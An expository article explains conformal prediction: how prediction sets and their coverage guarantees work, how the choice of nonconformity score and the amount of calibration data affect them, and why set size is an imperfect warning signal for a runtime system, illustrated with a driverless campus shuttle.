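# Conformal prediction sets as runtime uncertainty signals

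## Prediction sets, coverage and the runtime problem

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's output into a set of possible answers, with a stated probability that the set contains the true one. It works with any model that scores how well an answer fits an input, and it assumes very little about how the data were generated. The method dates from the late 1990s and spread widely once people began using neural networks for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. The set tends to be small when the model's uncertainty is low and large when it is high, so engineers have started to use its size at runtime as a signal to slow down, stop or call for help.

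A driverless shuttle on a fixed loop around a campus illustrates the need for such a cue. It has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that assigns each frame one of five labels: pedestrian, cyclist, car, debris or clear. The network outputs a label for every frame, including frames unlike anything in its training data. If a deer steps onto the road, the network has no label for it but still outputs one of the five.

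If the engineers measured 97% accuracy before launch, at ten frames a second the shuttle would still get about 18 labels wrong a minute, and the accuracy figure wouldn't identify which ones. In testing, someone can compare each label with the truth, but on the road the truth isn't known yet. The shuttle therefore needs a quantity it can compute from the frame alone and use to decide whether to act on the label and drive on, fall back to a safe behaviour such as walking pace or a full stop, or ask a remote operator watching the camera feed. Braking too often makes the shuttle poor transport, and asking takes time, during which a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h covers more than five metres each second.

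The obvious candidate for an uncertainty signal is the network's own confidence. The classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each of the five labels. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. The outputs are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to all five doesn't change the output. An image that matches no label well can therefore still get 99% confidence if one label's logit is far enough above the others.

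*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two images classified by a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. The network's top confidence was 1.0 on the first image, which it classified correctly, and 0.998 on the second, whose true label ranked 27th. A summary of the logits, taken before the softmax step, clearly separated the two, at 32.49 against 14.08. The pair was chosen to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

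*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026), by Tang, Du and colleagues, reports classifiers' average top confidence over whole image collections. An ordinary classifier trained on ten classes of vehicles and animals averaged 98% on familiar kinds of image. It averaged 84% on photographs of house numbers, where every available answer is wrong, and 87% on pure random noise. Equal confidence in all ten classes would give 10%. A hundred-class network was more confident on one type of noise, at 92%, than on its own test images, at 83%. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 11% on that same type of noise, close to the 10% baseline, but 82% on handwritten letters.

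Confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs, but by an unpredictable amount. Better training helps. Tang and colleagues trained their ten-class network with artificial in-between images, which lowered its average confidence on house numbers to 13%. On photographs from the hundred-class collection, the same network's confidence still averaged 65%. None of this gives the shuttle's engineers a number with a guarantee.

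### The terms, on the shuttle

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and adds a step after it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes this step as using fresh labelled data to adjust for the deficiencies of the softmax outputs.

The fresh data, called the calibration set, are labelled examples that the network never saw in training. For the shuttle, suppose the set is 99 frames from earlier runs, each labelled by a human annotator. The method also needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction for an input. A simple choice is one minus the network's confidence in that answer. If the network gives "cyclist" a confidence of 0.41 on some frame, "cyclist" scores 0.59. Other scores are possible, and choosing among them is a large part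 of the engineering.

The engineers also pick an error rate, written α, which is the share of prediction sets they will allow to miss the true answer. Say they pick 5%. They compute the score of the *true* label on each of the 99 calibration frames, sort the scores, and take the 95th smallest as a cutoff. Suppose it is 0.93. For each new frame, the shuttle then scores all five labels, and those that score 0.93 or less form the prediction set.

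If a frame has confidences of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.41 for cyclist, 0.06 for debris, 0.03 for car and 0.02 for clear, the scores are 0.52, 0.59, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98, and the prediction set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. On an empty stretch of road where "clear" has a confidence of 0.97, the set is {clear}. The natural rule is to let the vehicle drive on when the set is a singleton, meaning it contains exactly one answer.

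Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, or the observed share of cases in which it does. The target here is 1 − α, or 95%.

The last term, exchangeability, is the assumption the others depend on. A collection of examples is exchangeable if all the orders in which they might have arrived are equally likely (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, so exchangeability is the weaker requirement. The shuttle's 99 calibration frames and the new frame are exchangeable if every ordering of the 100 was as likely as the one that occurred. If all 99 calibration frames show dry asphalt and the new one shows snow that only started this morning, the frames are not exchangeable,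 because the snowy frame could only have come last.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee reads

$$P(\text{true answer} \in \text{prediction set}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the proof takes only a few lines. Call the calibration scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$, and let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the true label on the new frame. The shuttle cannot compute $S_{n+1}$, because it does not know the true label, but the number exists all the same. Let $k$ be $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up if it is not whole, and let the cutoff be the $k$-th smallest calibration score.

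1. The prediction set contains every label scoring at or below the cutoff. So it contains the true label exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is at or below the cutoff.
2. The scoring rule was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration frames or the new frame, and it treats all of them alike. If the $n+1$ frames are exchangeable, their $n+1$ scores are too.
3. With no ties, $S_{n+1}$ is therefore equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$.
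4. $S_{n+1}$ is at or below the cutoff exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower. That has probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The chance of exceeding the cutoff is at most α.

With 99 calibration frames and α at 5%, $k$ is 95. The set misses only if the new score ranks 96th to 100th out of 100, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only raise coverage, since a score equal to the cutoff counts as inside. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, here one percentage point. If the engineers ask for an error rate below 1% with only 99 frames, $k$ is 100. There is no hundredth calibration score, so the method has to return all five labels every time, which meets the coverage target but gives no information.

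The proof does not require the network to be accurate or its confidences to be meaningful. It also does not use the distribution of campus traffic, which nobody knows. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the result holds at any sample size and even when the model fits the data very poorly.

The proof does use step 2. The calibration frames must stay out of training, because a network scores better on frames it has learned from, and the new frame would then tend to rank too high. The new frame must also be exchangeable with the old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that exchangeability can fail when people deploy a model in new environments, which vehicles routinely enter.

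The probability in the theorem is also an average over all the frames the shuttle might meet and all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. If a fifth of the frames come at night, 99% coverage by day and 79% by night still satisfy the theorem, because they average out to 95%. An unlucky batch of calibration frames can also leave one particular shuttle with somewhat less than 95% coverage for as long as it uses them.

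The 95% describes the procedure before anyone sees the data, not any single set the shuttle has already produced. Shafer and Vovk insist on this, following Jerzy Neyman's 1937 account of confidence intervals. A set holding all five labels certainly contains the true one, while an empty set, which some scores and cutoffs allow, certainly does not. A procedure that is right 95% of the time can produce either set, so nobody who sees one of them should offer 19-to-1 odds that it contains the true label.

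### Where the method came from

An early form of the rank argument appears in *Learning by Transduction* (1998), by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. They used support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training examples, called support vectors. To classify a new example, they trained the machine twice, once with each possible label. Suppose the new example becomes a support vector under one of the labels, and only 5% of all the examples are support vectors. By symmetry, every example had the same 5% chance of being one. Accepting that label therefore means accepting a one-in-twenty coincidence, which counts as evidence for the other label. The paper compares being wrong at that level to winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair lottery.

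They tested the method on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. Choosing labels by this rule produced five errors and one undecided case, while the standard machine made one error. So they kept the standard machine's predictions and used the new calculation to attach a confidence to each. People still use the method this way, adding it to an existing predictor without changing the predictor itself.

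Retraining for every candidate label is impractical for a camera, since the shuttle would need five training runs per frame. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues called the existing methods "quite often" computationally inefficient and proposed a version that trains once and calibrates on separate data. This is split conformal prediction, the procedure described above and the most widely used form. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book was published in 2005 and set out the theory in full.

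### Two different claims

People who use prediction sets in running systems tend to assume that the set contains the truth 95% of the time and that its size indicates risk. They take a large set to mean danger and, more consequentially, a small set to mean safety. The coverage claim is a theorem under exchangeability. The claim about size is an empirical one that depends on the model, the score and the stream of inputs, and it can be false even when the theorem holds.

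Prediction sets can meet their coverage guarantee even when their size is useless as a signal. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which random noise replaces the nonconformity score. On the shuttle, every label on every frame would then get a random number, and each label would fall at or below the cutoff about 95% of the time. This includes the true label, so coverage would still be the promised 95%. The sets would contain all five labels on roughly 77% of frames and four on most of the rest, but whether a given frame got four or five would have nothing to do with what was on the road.

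Real scores do much better than noise, and a large set generally indicates uncertainty, as the textbooks say, but that information comes from the score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that sets are smaller for easy inputs and larger for hard ones if the scores roughly rank inputs by how wrong the model is. Coverage alone does not determine even the average set size. On CIFAR-100, with a 5% error rate, Akhavan Attar and colleagues compared a standard score with a version reweighted by their logit summary. Both covered 95% of test images, but the sets averaged 8.2 labels with the standard score and 6.2 with the reweighted one.

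The same paper argues that scores built on softmax confidence have the same faults as softmax confidence, so an ambiguous or unfamiliar image that happens to get high confidence also gets a misleadingly small set. This is the most worrying failure for the shuttle. If the network assigns "clear" a score of 0.98 when the deer is in view, the prediction set is {clear} and the shuttle drives on. A set of {pedestrian, cyclist} is twice the size but nearly harmless, because the shuttle should brake for either. The shuttle's engineers have to measure, on frames that include the deer, whether large sets identify the frames where the shuttle is about to make a bad mistake.

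## Building the set: score, error rate and calibration data

Apart from the choice of score, the recipe for a prediction set hardly changes between applications. In general form, split conformal prediction works like this:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts. Train the model on one part and keep the other, with $n$ examples, as the calibration set.
2. Fix an error rate α and a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$ for answer $y$ on input $x$.
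3. Compute the score of the true answer on each calibration example and sort the $n$ results.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest as the cutoff $\hat q$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the cutoff is infinite and every answer gets in.
5. For each new input, score every candidate answer and output those with $s(x,y)\le \hat q$.

The engineers do steps 1 to 4 once, before launch. On the road, the shuttle runs only step 5, which takes five comparisons per frame.

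The score has to be final before step 3. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who calibrates two models and then keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer applies, because the analyst used the calibration examples, but not the new example, to pick the model. Trying several scores on the calibration set and keeping the one that gives the smallest sets invalidates the guarantee for the same reason. Engineers who want to compare models or scores need a separate batch of labelled data.

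### The threshold score, by hand

The score is again one minus the network's probability for the label. Suppose the shuttle has only nine calibration frames, whose true labels score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.90. With α at 0.2, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.62. A label therefore enters the set if its probability is at least 0.38.

Now take three new frames, with probabilities listed in the order pedestrian, cyclist, car, debris, clear:

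- Frame A: 0.85, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02
- Frame B: 0.45, 0.40, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03
- Frame C: 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10

Frame A gets {pedestrian} and frame B gets {pedestrian, cyclist}. Frame C gets an empty set because even its best label falls below 0.38. The network's output is most uncertain for C, yet C has the smallest set. An alarm that reacts only to sets of two or more labels would miss frame C.

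Empty sets can also occur with far more than nine calibration frames. Under this score, every non-empty set contains the network's top label. If the top label is right on 90% of frames and no set is empty, coverage is at least 90%, even when the target is 80%. But with a large calibration set and no tied scores, average coverage stays very close to the 80% target, so at least about a tenth of the frames must get an empty set. At a fixed α, improving the network makes empty sets more common.

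The cutoff also limits how large a set can get. Three labels with a probability of at least 0.38 each would add up to more than one, so no set can contain more than two. With the higher cutoff of 0.93 in the earlier example, a label needs only 0.07. A set can then contain all five labels, and it can't be empty, because the most probable of five labels always has at least 0.20. The choice of α therefore affects the range of set sizes available to an alarm, as well as how often the sets miss the true label.

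The threshold score gives the smallest sets on average. Angelopoulos and Bates add that it tends to cover easy groups of inputs more often than the target rate and hard groups less often, which is a drawback in a warning signal.

### Adding up probabilities

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, attribute the problem to using one probability threshold for every input, whether one label has nearly all the probability or all the labels have about the same. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, one could build the smallest set with a 90% chance of containing the true label by sorting the labels by probability and taking them from the top until their total reached 90%. An input whose probability is spread over many labels would need a larger set. Real probabilities are not exactly right, so their method, adaptive prediction sets (APS),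 keeps the sorting but uses the calibration data to decide where to stop.

In its simplest form, the APS score of a label is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it:

$$s(x,y)=\hat\pi_{(1)}(x)+\hat\pi_{(2)}(x)+\dots+\hat\pi_{(r)}(x),$$

where $\hat\pi_{(1)}(x)$ is the largest probability for input $x$, and so on down, and $r$ is the rank of label $y$. On frame B the scores are 0.45, 0.85, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. Assume that calibration with this score gave a cutoff of 0.90. Frame B then keeps two labels. Frame A keeps one, because its second label already scores 0.91. Frame C has scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00 and keeps four. The sizes are now 1, 2 and 4, in the order of the network's confusion.

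The sample code from Angelopoulos and Bates differs from their formula. The code keeps labels whose running total is at or below the cutoff, as above. The formula takes every label whose running total is strictly below the cutoff and then adds the next one, which gives 2, 3 and 4 labels on the same frames. Frame A is then no longer a singleton, so a shuttle that drives on only for singletons would treat it as doubtful. Anyone reading set sizes from a software library needs to know which version it uses.

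The extra label prevents empty sets. On the empty stretch of road, for example, "clear" has a probability of 0.97, so its APS score is also 0.97. That is above the cutoff of 0.90, so without the extra label the set would be empty. An empty set under APS therefore means that the network gave one label a very high probability, whereas under the threshold score it means that the network spread its probability over several labels.

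Romano and colleagues deal with this oddity by subtracting from each label's score a random fraction, between zero and one, of the label's own probability. If the network's probabilities are right, the true label's score is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every input, so a single cutoff gives every input the same coverage. In one of their examples, the top label has a probability of 0.6 and the target coverage is 0.5. The ideal randomised set leaves that label out one time in six, which makes the coverage 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

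That precision is of little use in an alarm. With the cutoff still at 0.90, the randomised version would give frame A the set {pedestrian} one time in six and {pedestrian, cyclist} the rest of the time. On a parked shuttle facing an unchanging scene, the size of the set could change up to ten times a second. It seems better to leave out the randomness, add the extra label and accept coverage somewhat above the target.

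Romano and colleagues tested whether APS covers hard inputs more reliably than other methods. They used simulated data with ten classes, where one feature took one value for a fifth of the inputs and a very different value for the rest. All the methods covered 90% overall. The researchers then searched for the slice of inputs, containing at least a tenth of the data, where coverage was worst. The threshold score's coverage there was well below 90%, even with the true probabilities. APS stayed at about 90% with the true probabilities and was at most slightly below with probabilities from a trained classifier. On real handwritten digits, with a neural network, APS again kept its coverage in the worst slice, with sets about as large as those of the other methods. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, every method's coverage in the worst slice was too low, apparently because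 the forest estimated the probabilities badly. So APS's coverage in the worst slice also depends on the quality of the probabilities, though its overall guarantee doesn't.

With many classes, APS has a different problem. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, gives hundreds of labels tiny probabilities whose order is mostly noise. To reach the cutoff, APS often has to take in a long run of them. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) adds a penalty for low-ranked labels, and the result is regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS):

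$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y)=s(x,y)+\lambda\cdot\max(0,\,r-k_{\text{reg}}).$$

RAPS adds no penalty to labels ranked $k_{\text{reg}}$ or better, and adds a penalty of λ for each rank beyond that. For ResNeXt-101, a large ImageNet network, the average set size fell from 19.7 labels with APS to 2.00 with RAPS.

The penalty also reduces the differences in set size that an alarm relies on. The table shows the penalty's effect on the shuttle's frames with $k_{\text{reg}}$ at 2. The cutoff stays at 0.90 to isolate that effect, though in practice the engineers would recompute it for each penalty.

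| Frame | Threshold, cutoff 0.62 | APS, cutoff 0.90 | APS with the extra label | RAPS, λ = 0.05 | RAPS, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With the heavier penalty, frames B and C have sets of the same size, although the network narrows B down to two road users and barely narrows C down at all. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* reports the same pattern on real images, where a heavy penalty caps the size of the sets and leaves the hard images covered less often than the target. RAPS makes sense for a thousand classes, where sets of 20 labels are of little use. The shuttle has only five labels and no long tail to trim, so plain APS looks like the better starting point.

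### When the answer is a number

Suppose the shuttle has a second model that estimates the distance in metres to whatever is ahead. Its prediction set is an interval. The obvious score is the absolute residual, $|y-\hat f(x)|$, the gap between the true distance and the estimate. If the cutoff is 3 m, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 3 m.

With the plain residual as the score, the interval is plus or minus 3 m on every frame, at noon and in fog, because the cutoff is a single number computed before launch. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the interval is always 6 m wide, so its width can't show which frames are more uncertain. People who expect conformal sets to grow with uncertainty can easily miss this, since the plain residual is the textbook default. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) notes the same limitation and uses quantile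 regression, described below, to get around it.

A small change fixes the constant width. The engineers train a further model $\hat\sigma(x)$ to estimate how large the error is likely to be on a given input, and divide by it:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{|y-\hat f(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)}, \qquad \text{interval: } \hat f(x)\pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x).$$

If $\hat\sigma$ is 0.5 m on a clear frame and 2 m on a foggy one, a cutoff of 1.8 gives margins of 0.9 m and 3.6 m. The error estimate $\hat\sigma$ can come from almost any source. Angelopoulos and Bates list, among others, the disagreement between several networks trained on the same task and the change in the output after small disturbances to the input.

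Calibration contributes little to the warning, because the width is $\hat\sigma(x)$ times a constant, and $\hat\sigma$ alone determines which inputs get the widest intervals. Calibration sets the constant so that the intervals cover the promised share of cases on average. If $\hat\sigma$ ranks the inputs badly, the widths will too. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that learned models of the error are often poor, and that an estimate of spread needn't be directly related to the quantiles that an interval requires.

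They prefer to estimate those quantiles directly. A quantile is a level that the true value stays below with a given probability. To learn the 95% quantile, a model trains with a penalty that is 19 times as large for a guess that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. The average penalty is lowest when the true value stays below the guess 95% of the time. A model trained for both the 5% and the 95% quantile outputs an interval that should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The interval can be lopsided and vary freely in width.

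Such intervals come with no guarantee. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that those from neural networks can cover far less than they should, while those from quantile forests, another type of model, are often too wide. Their remedy is to calibrate with the score

$$s(x,y)=\max\{\hat t_{\text{lo}}(x)-y,\;\; y-\hat t_{\text{hi}}(x)\},$$

where $\hat t_{\text{lo}}$ and $\hat t_{\text{hi}}$ are the two estimated quantiles. The score measures how far the true value lies outside the interval, and it is negative if the value lies inside. Say the model outputs 18 m to 24 m. A true distance of 25 m scores 1, and a true distance of 20 m scores −2. The final interval moves both ends outward by the cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives 17.5 m to 24.5 m. If the original intervals were too wide, the cutoff comes out negative and the interval shrinks.

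The paper compares the three scores on simulated data whose noise depends strongly on the input. With a 90% target, all three covered between 91% and 92%. The plain residual intervals all had a length of 2.91, while the scaled intervals averaged 2.86 and the quantile intervals 1.99. The quantile method also tended to give shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven real datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested the quantile method against another way of combining quantile regression with conformal calibration and found that it typically gave tighter intervals.

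The shuttle can hit an object that is nearer than the lower end of the interval, while an object beyond the upper end only causes some unnecessary braking. Romano and colleagues also prove coverage for a version that calibrates each end separately. The engineers could then allow misses in 1% of cases on the near side and 9% on the far side, and still have 90% coverage overall.

### How many calibration examples

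Step 4 gives a finite cutoff only if $k$ is at most $n$, so the number of calibration examples, $n$, must be at least $1/\alpha-1$. That is 9 examples for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5%, and 999 for 0.1%.

With so few calibration examples, the guarantee holds but is not very reassuring, because it is an average over calibration sets, and the shuttle will use the cutoff from just one of them for months. That cutoff may cover more or less than the target share of future frames.

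The spread of that number is known exactly. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie. Replace each score by the share of all possible scores that lie at or below it. This turns the calibration scores into $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the data. The coverage of the shuttle's cutoff is the $k$-th smallest of those numbers, which follows a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve on the range from 0 to 1:

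$$\text{coverage}\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

When $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, the average coverage across calibration sets is exactly $1-\alpha$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)}$. For a 10% error rate, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration examples and about 1 point with 1,000.

The shuttle in the earlier example had 99 calibration frames and a 5% error rate. Consistent with the theorem, the formula gives a 44% chance that its true coverage is below the 95% target and about a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%.

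Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the same number and calculates that, with a 90% target, coverage has about a 96% chance of falling between 88% and 92%. Halving the spread in coverage takes four times as many examples. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) calculates the distribution of coverage for several image collections, including the driving datasets Cityscapes and BDD100k. The coverage measured over repeated random calibration sets agreed with these calculations.

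A camera that takes ten frames a second records a thousand in 100 seconds of driving. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand consecutive labelled frames carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. The Beta formula assumes independent examples, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Using one frame per lap, over many laps in different conditions, would come much closer to meeting that assumption.

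Even a large collection can have too little data for some kinds of input. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that engineers often want to calibrate separately for each kind, and that some are rare. If the shuttle's team wants a separate cutoff for rainy nights, only frames from those nights count towards $n$. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues argue that when $n$ is small, the average guarantee gives too little information about the one predictor in use, and they propose a guarantee about that predictor instead.

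### A stricter error rate for more confidence

The Beta distribution shows how to get such a guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues run the same procedure at a stricter error rate α′, chosen so that the chance of ending up below the real target is at most some small δ. In terms of ranks, the engineers look for the smallest $k$ with

$$P\big(\text{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k) < 1-\alpha\big)\le\delta.$$

With 99 calibration frames, a 95% coverage target and δ at 10%, the threshold is the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. This is the same as running the procedure at α′ = 2%, and it lowers the chance that coverage falls below 95% from 44% to about 4%. Using the 97th score would leave that chance at 12%, above the 10% that δ allows.

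For a 90% target and the same δ, the price at different sample sizes is:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of coverage | Error rate α′ to use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 9.6% |

With 100 calibration examples, the engineers have to give up almost half of their error allowance, which makes the sets larger. With 10,000, the correction hardly matters. The correction also raises the minimum number of examples from 9 to 22.

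This works because split conformal prediction trains the model once and keeps it fixed. The older form of the method, which retrains the model for every candidate answer, lacks this assurance. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which a fraction of about α of all datasets produce sets that never contain the truth, while the other datasets have high enough coverage to make up for this in the average. The score is highly artificial, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better, but no general theorem rules out the problem.

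Holding data back for calibration leaves less for training. For cases where labels are very scarce, Romano and colleagues offer a cross-validation version of APS, which trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and scores each example with a model that hasn't seen it. This lets every example be used for both training and calibration. The proven coverage drops to roughly $1-2\alpha$, although the coverage measured in their experiments usually stayed at $1-\alpha$ or above.

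### Checking the coverage, and stopping early

Before launch, the engineers should test the finished sets on labelled frames that were not used for training or calibration. The observed coverage won't match the target exactly, because the calibration and test frames are both random draws. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives a Beta-binomial distribution for the number of test frames whose sets contain the true label. This is a binomial distribution whose success rate itself follows a Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration frames, 1,000 test frames and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is about 1.3 percentage points, so 88% is unremarkable but 84% almost certainly means that something is wrong.

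A single test gives only one measurement of coverage, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the calibration and test frames, splitting them again at random at least 100 times, and averaging the coverage. This takes little compute, because the scores are computed once and reshuffled for each split. An average far from the target coverage points to a mistake in the code.

Random reshuffling guarantees that the two halves are exchangeable, so the check would pass even if every frame came from one sunny week in June. To find out whether the cutoff will hold for later data, the engineers can calibrate on the earlier weeks and test on the later ones.

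All of this assumes that $n$ is fixed in advance. A team may instead keep labelling frames, recompute the cutoff as it goes, and stop when the sets look small enough to be useful. This stopping rule favours calibration sets that give a low cutoff by chance, and a low cutoff reduces coverage as well as set size.

Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, extend the method to this case, so that coverage holds whenever the analyst decides to stop, even if that decision depends on the data. They prove that this is the same as requiring the lowest coverage during a run to average at least $1-\alpha$ across runs. Ordinary split conformal prediction doesn't meet this requirement. In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 observations each, with a 90% target, its lowest coverage averaged 83.8%.

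Their method has the same steps but uses a higher-ranked score as the cutoff at each moment. The analyst divides the error allowance among the possible stopping times in advance, and can put most of it where stopping is likely, such as around 1,000 frames. In the same simulation, the lowest coverage averaged 89.0%, much closer to the target but still slightly below it. The observations must be independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The sets are also larger than ordinary ones, though the difference shrinks as examples accumulate.

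## What set size does and does not say about one prediction

When the cutoff is fixed and road conditions match the calibration data, the prediction set for each frame can contain all five labels, several, one or none. A set of all five always includes the correct label, but it gives no information about the road. If the set contains several labels, the right action depends on which ones they are. The shuttle should brake for {pedestrian, cyclist} whichever label is correct, but {debris, clear} doesn't settle whether it should brake. A set with one label is the best candidate for acting on, but that label can still be wrong.

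An empty set never contains the true label, so an alarm that goes off only at two or more labels would let the shuttle drive on in the one case where the set is certainly wrong. The shuttle must therefore drive on only if the set has exactly one label. Some methods put the network's top label into every empty set. This can't lower coverage, but Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* that it also removes the warning an empty set gives. The shuttle would then get a one-label set and drive on, where the empty set would have stopped it.

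### How often a singleton is wrong

Coverage of 95% is an average over prediction sets of every size. A set that contains every label always includes the correct one, so all the misses occur among smaller sets, and singletons can be right less than 95% of the time.

Take 1,000 frames with 50 misses, as a 5% error rate allows. If 800 of the frames get singletons and all 50 misses fall among them, 6.25% of the singletons are wrong. If only 100 frames get singletons, the same 50 misses could make half of them wrong. In general,

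$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{singleton})=\frac{P(\text{miss and singleton})}{P(\text{singleton})}\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{singleton})},$$

because the misses among singletons can't outnumber all the misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same inequality for any group of inputs.

This is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower, because some of the misses come from sets of two or three labels and every empty set is a miss. If 30 of the 1,000 frames get empty sets, at most 20 of the 50 misses are left for the 800 singletons, which is a miss rate of at most 2.5%.

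With only two labels, the limit becomes an equation. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) starts from the fact that a two-label set is never wrong and an empty set always is, so singletons must account for all the remaining errors. If the overall error rate is exactly α,

$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{singleton})=\frac{\alpha-P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{singleton})}.$$

Suppose the shuttle's only labels were "obstacle" and "clear", no sets were empty, and 40% of frames had singletons. One singleton in eight would then be wrong, even if the sets had exactly the target coverage of 95%.

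Singletons can have high error rates. In *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency* (2021), practically all singletons contained the true label on the easiest dataset, but only 77.5% did on the hardest. These figures are averages over five target error rates and three nonconformity scores, so they don't correspond to any single target. The share of correct singletons closely followed the classifier's accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9 on three of the five datasets, so calibration did not make up for a weak model.

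In drug discovery, a singleton {active} marks a compound as worth pursuing. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a more extreme case from this field, in which more than 30% of such sets were wrong at a target error rate of 1%. By the inequality above, overall coverage could still be 99% if those sets made up no more than about one case in thirty.

Some methods aim for singletons. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a score that often cuts the share of non-singletons by about 20%, with a small increase in average set size and the usual overall coverage. With 200 non-singletons in 1,000 frames, that would mean 40 more singletons. The upper limit on the error rate among singletons would fall slightly, from 6.25% to 5.95%. The actual error rate could still rise, because the 40 new singletons would come from frames for which the previous score did not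 give a single label. Anyone who acts on singletons should measure the error rate among them before adopting such a score.

### Recalibrating on the selected cases

Acting only on singletons is a form of selection. The shuttle needs what Jin and Ren call selection-conditional coverage, meaning that the set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ given that the rule selected this case. They warn about diagnostic systems that refer patients with large sets to a doctor, because these systems implicitly approve the small sets.

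Ordinary calibration doesn't provide this because selection breaks exchangeability. The new frame has passed a test that many of the calibration frames would have failed. The remedy is to compare it only with calibration frames that would have passed too, which Jin and Ren call the reference set. A simple version for the shuttle would work like this:

1. Compute a first cutoff from one batch of labelled frames.
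2. Take a second batch and keep only the frames that get a singleton under the first cutoff.
3. Compute a second cutoff from the true labels' scores on those frames, using the usual rank.
4. On the road, whenever a frame gets a singleton under the first cutoff, rebuild its set with the second.

With two batches, the selection rule is fixed before step 2 and depends only on the frame. Jin and Ren's own method needs just one batch. For each calibration frame, it checks whether the rule would have selected that frame if the frame and the new one had swapped places. This works for any rule that ignores the order of the calibration data. In their tests on drug discovery and health risk prediction, ordinary sets sometimes covered the selected cases too rarely and sometimes more often than necessary, while the recalibrated sets reached the target.

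Suppose the second batch contains 800 frames with singleton sets, of which 48 are wrong. For 95% coverage, the new cutoff is the 761st smallest of the 800 scores. Only 752 of the true labels scored at or below the first cutoff, so the new cutoff has to be higher, and some of the singletons gain another label.

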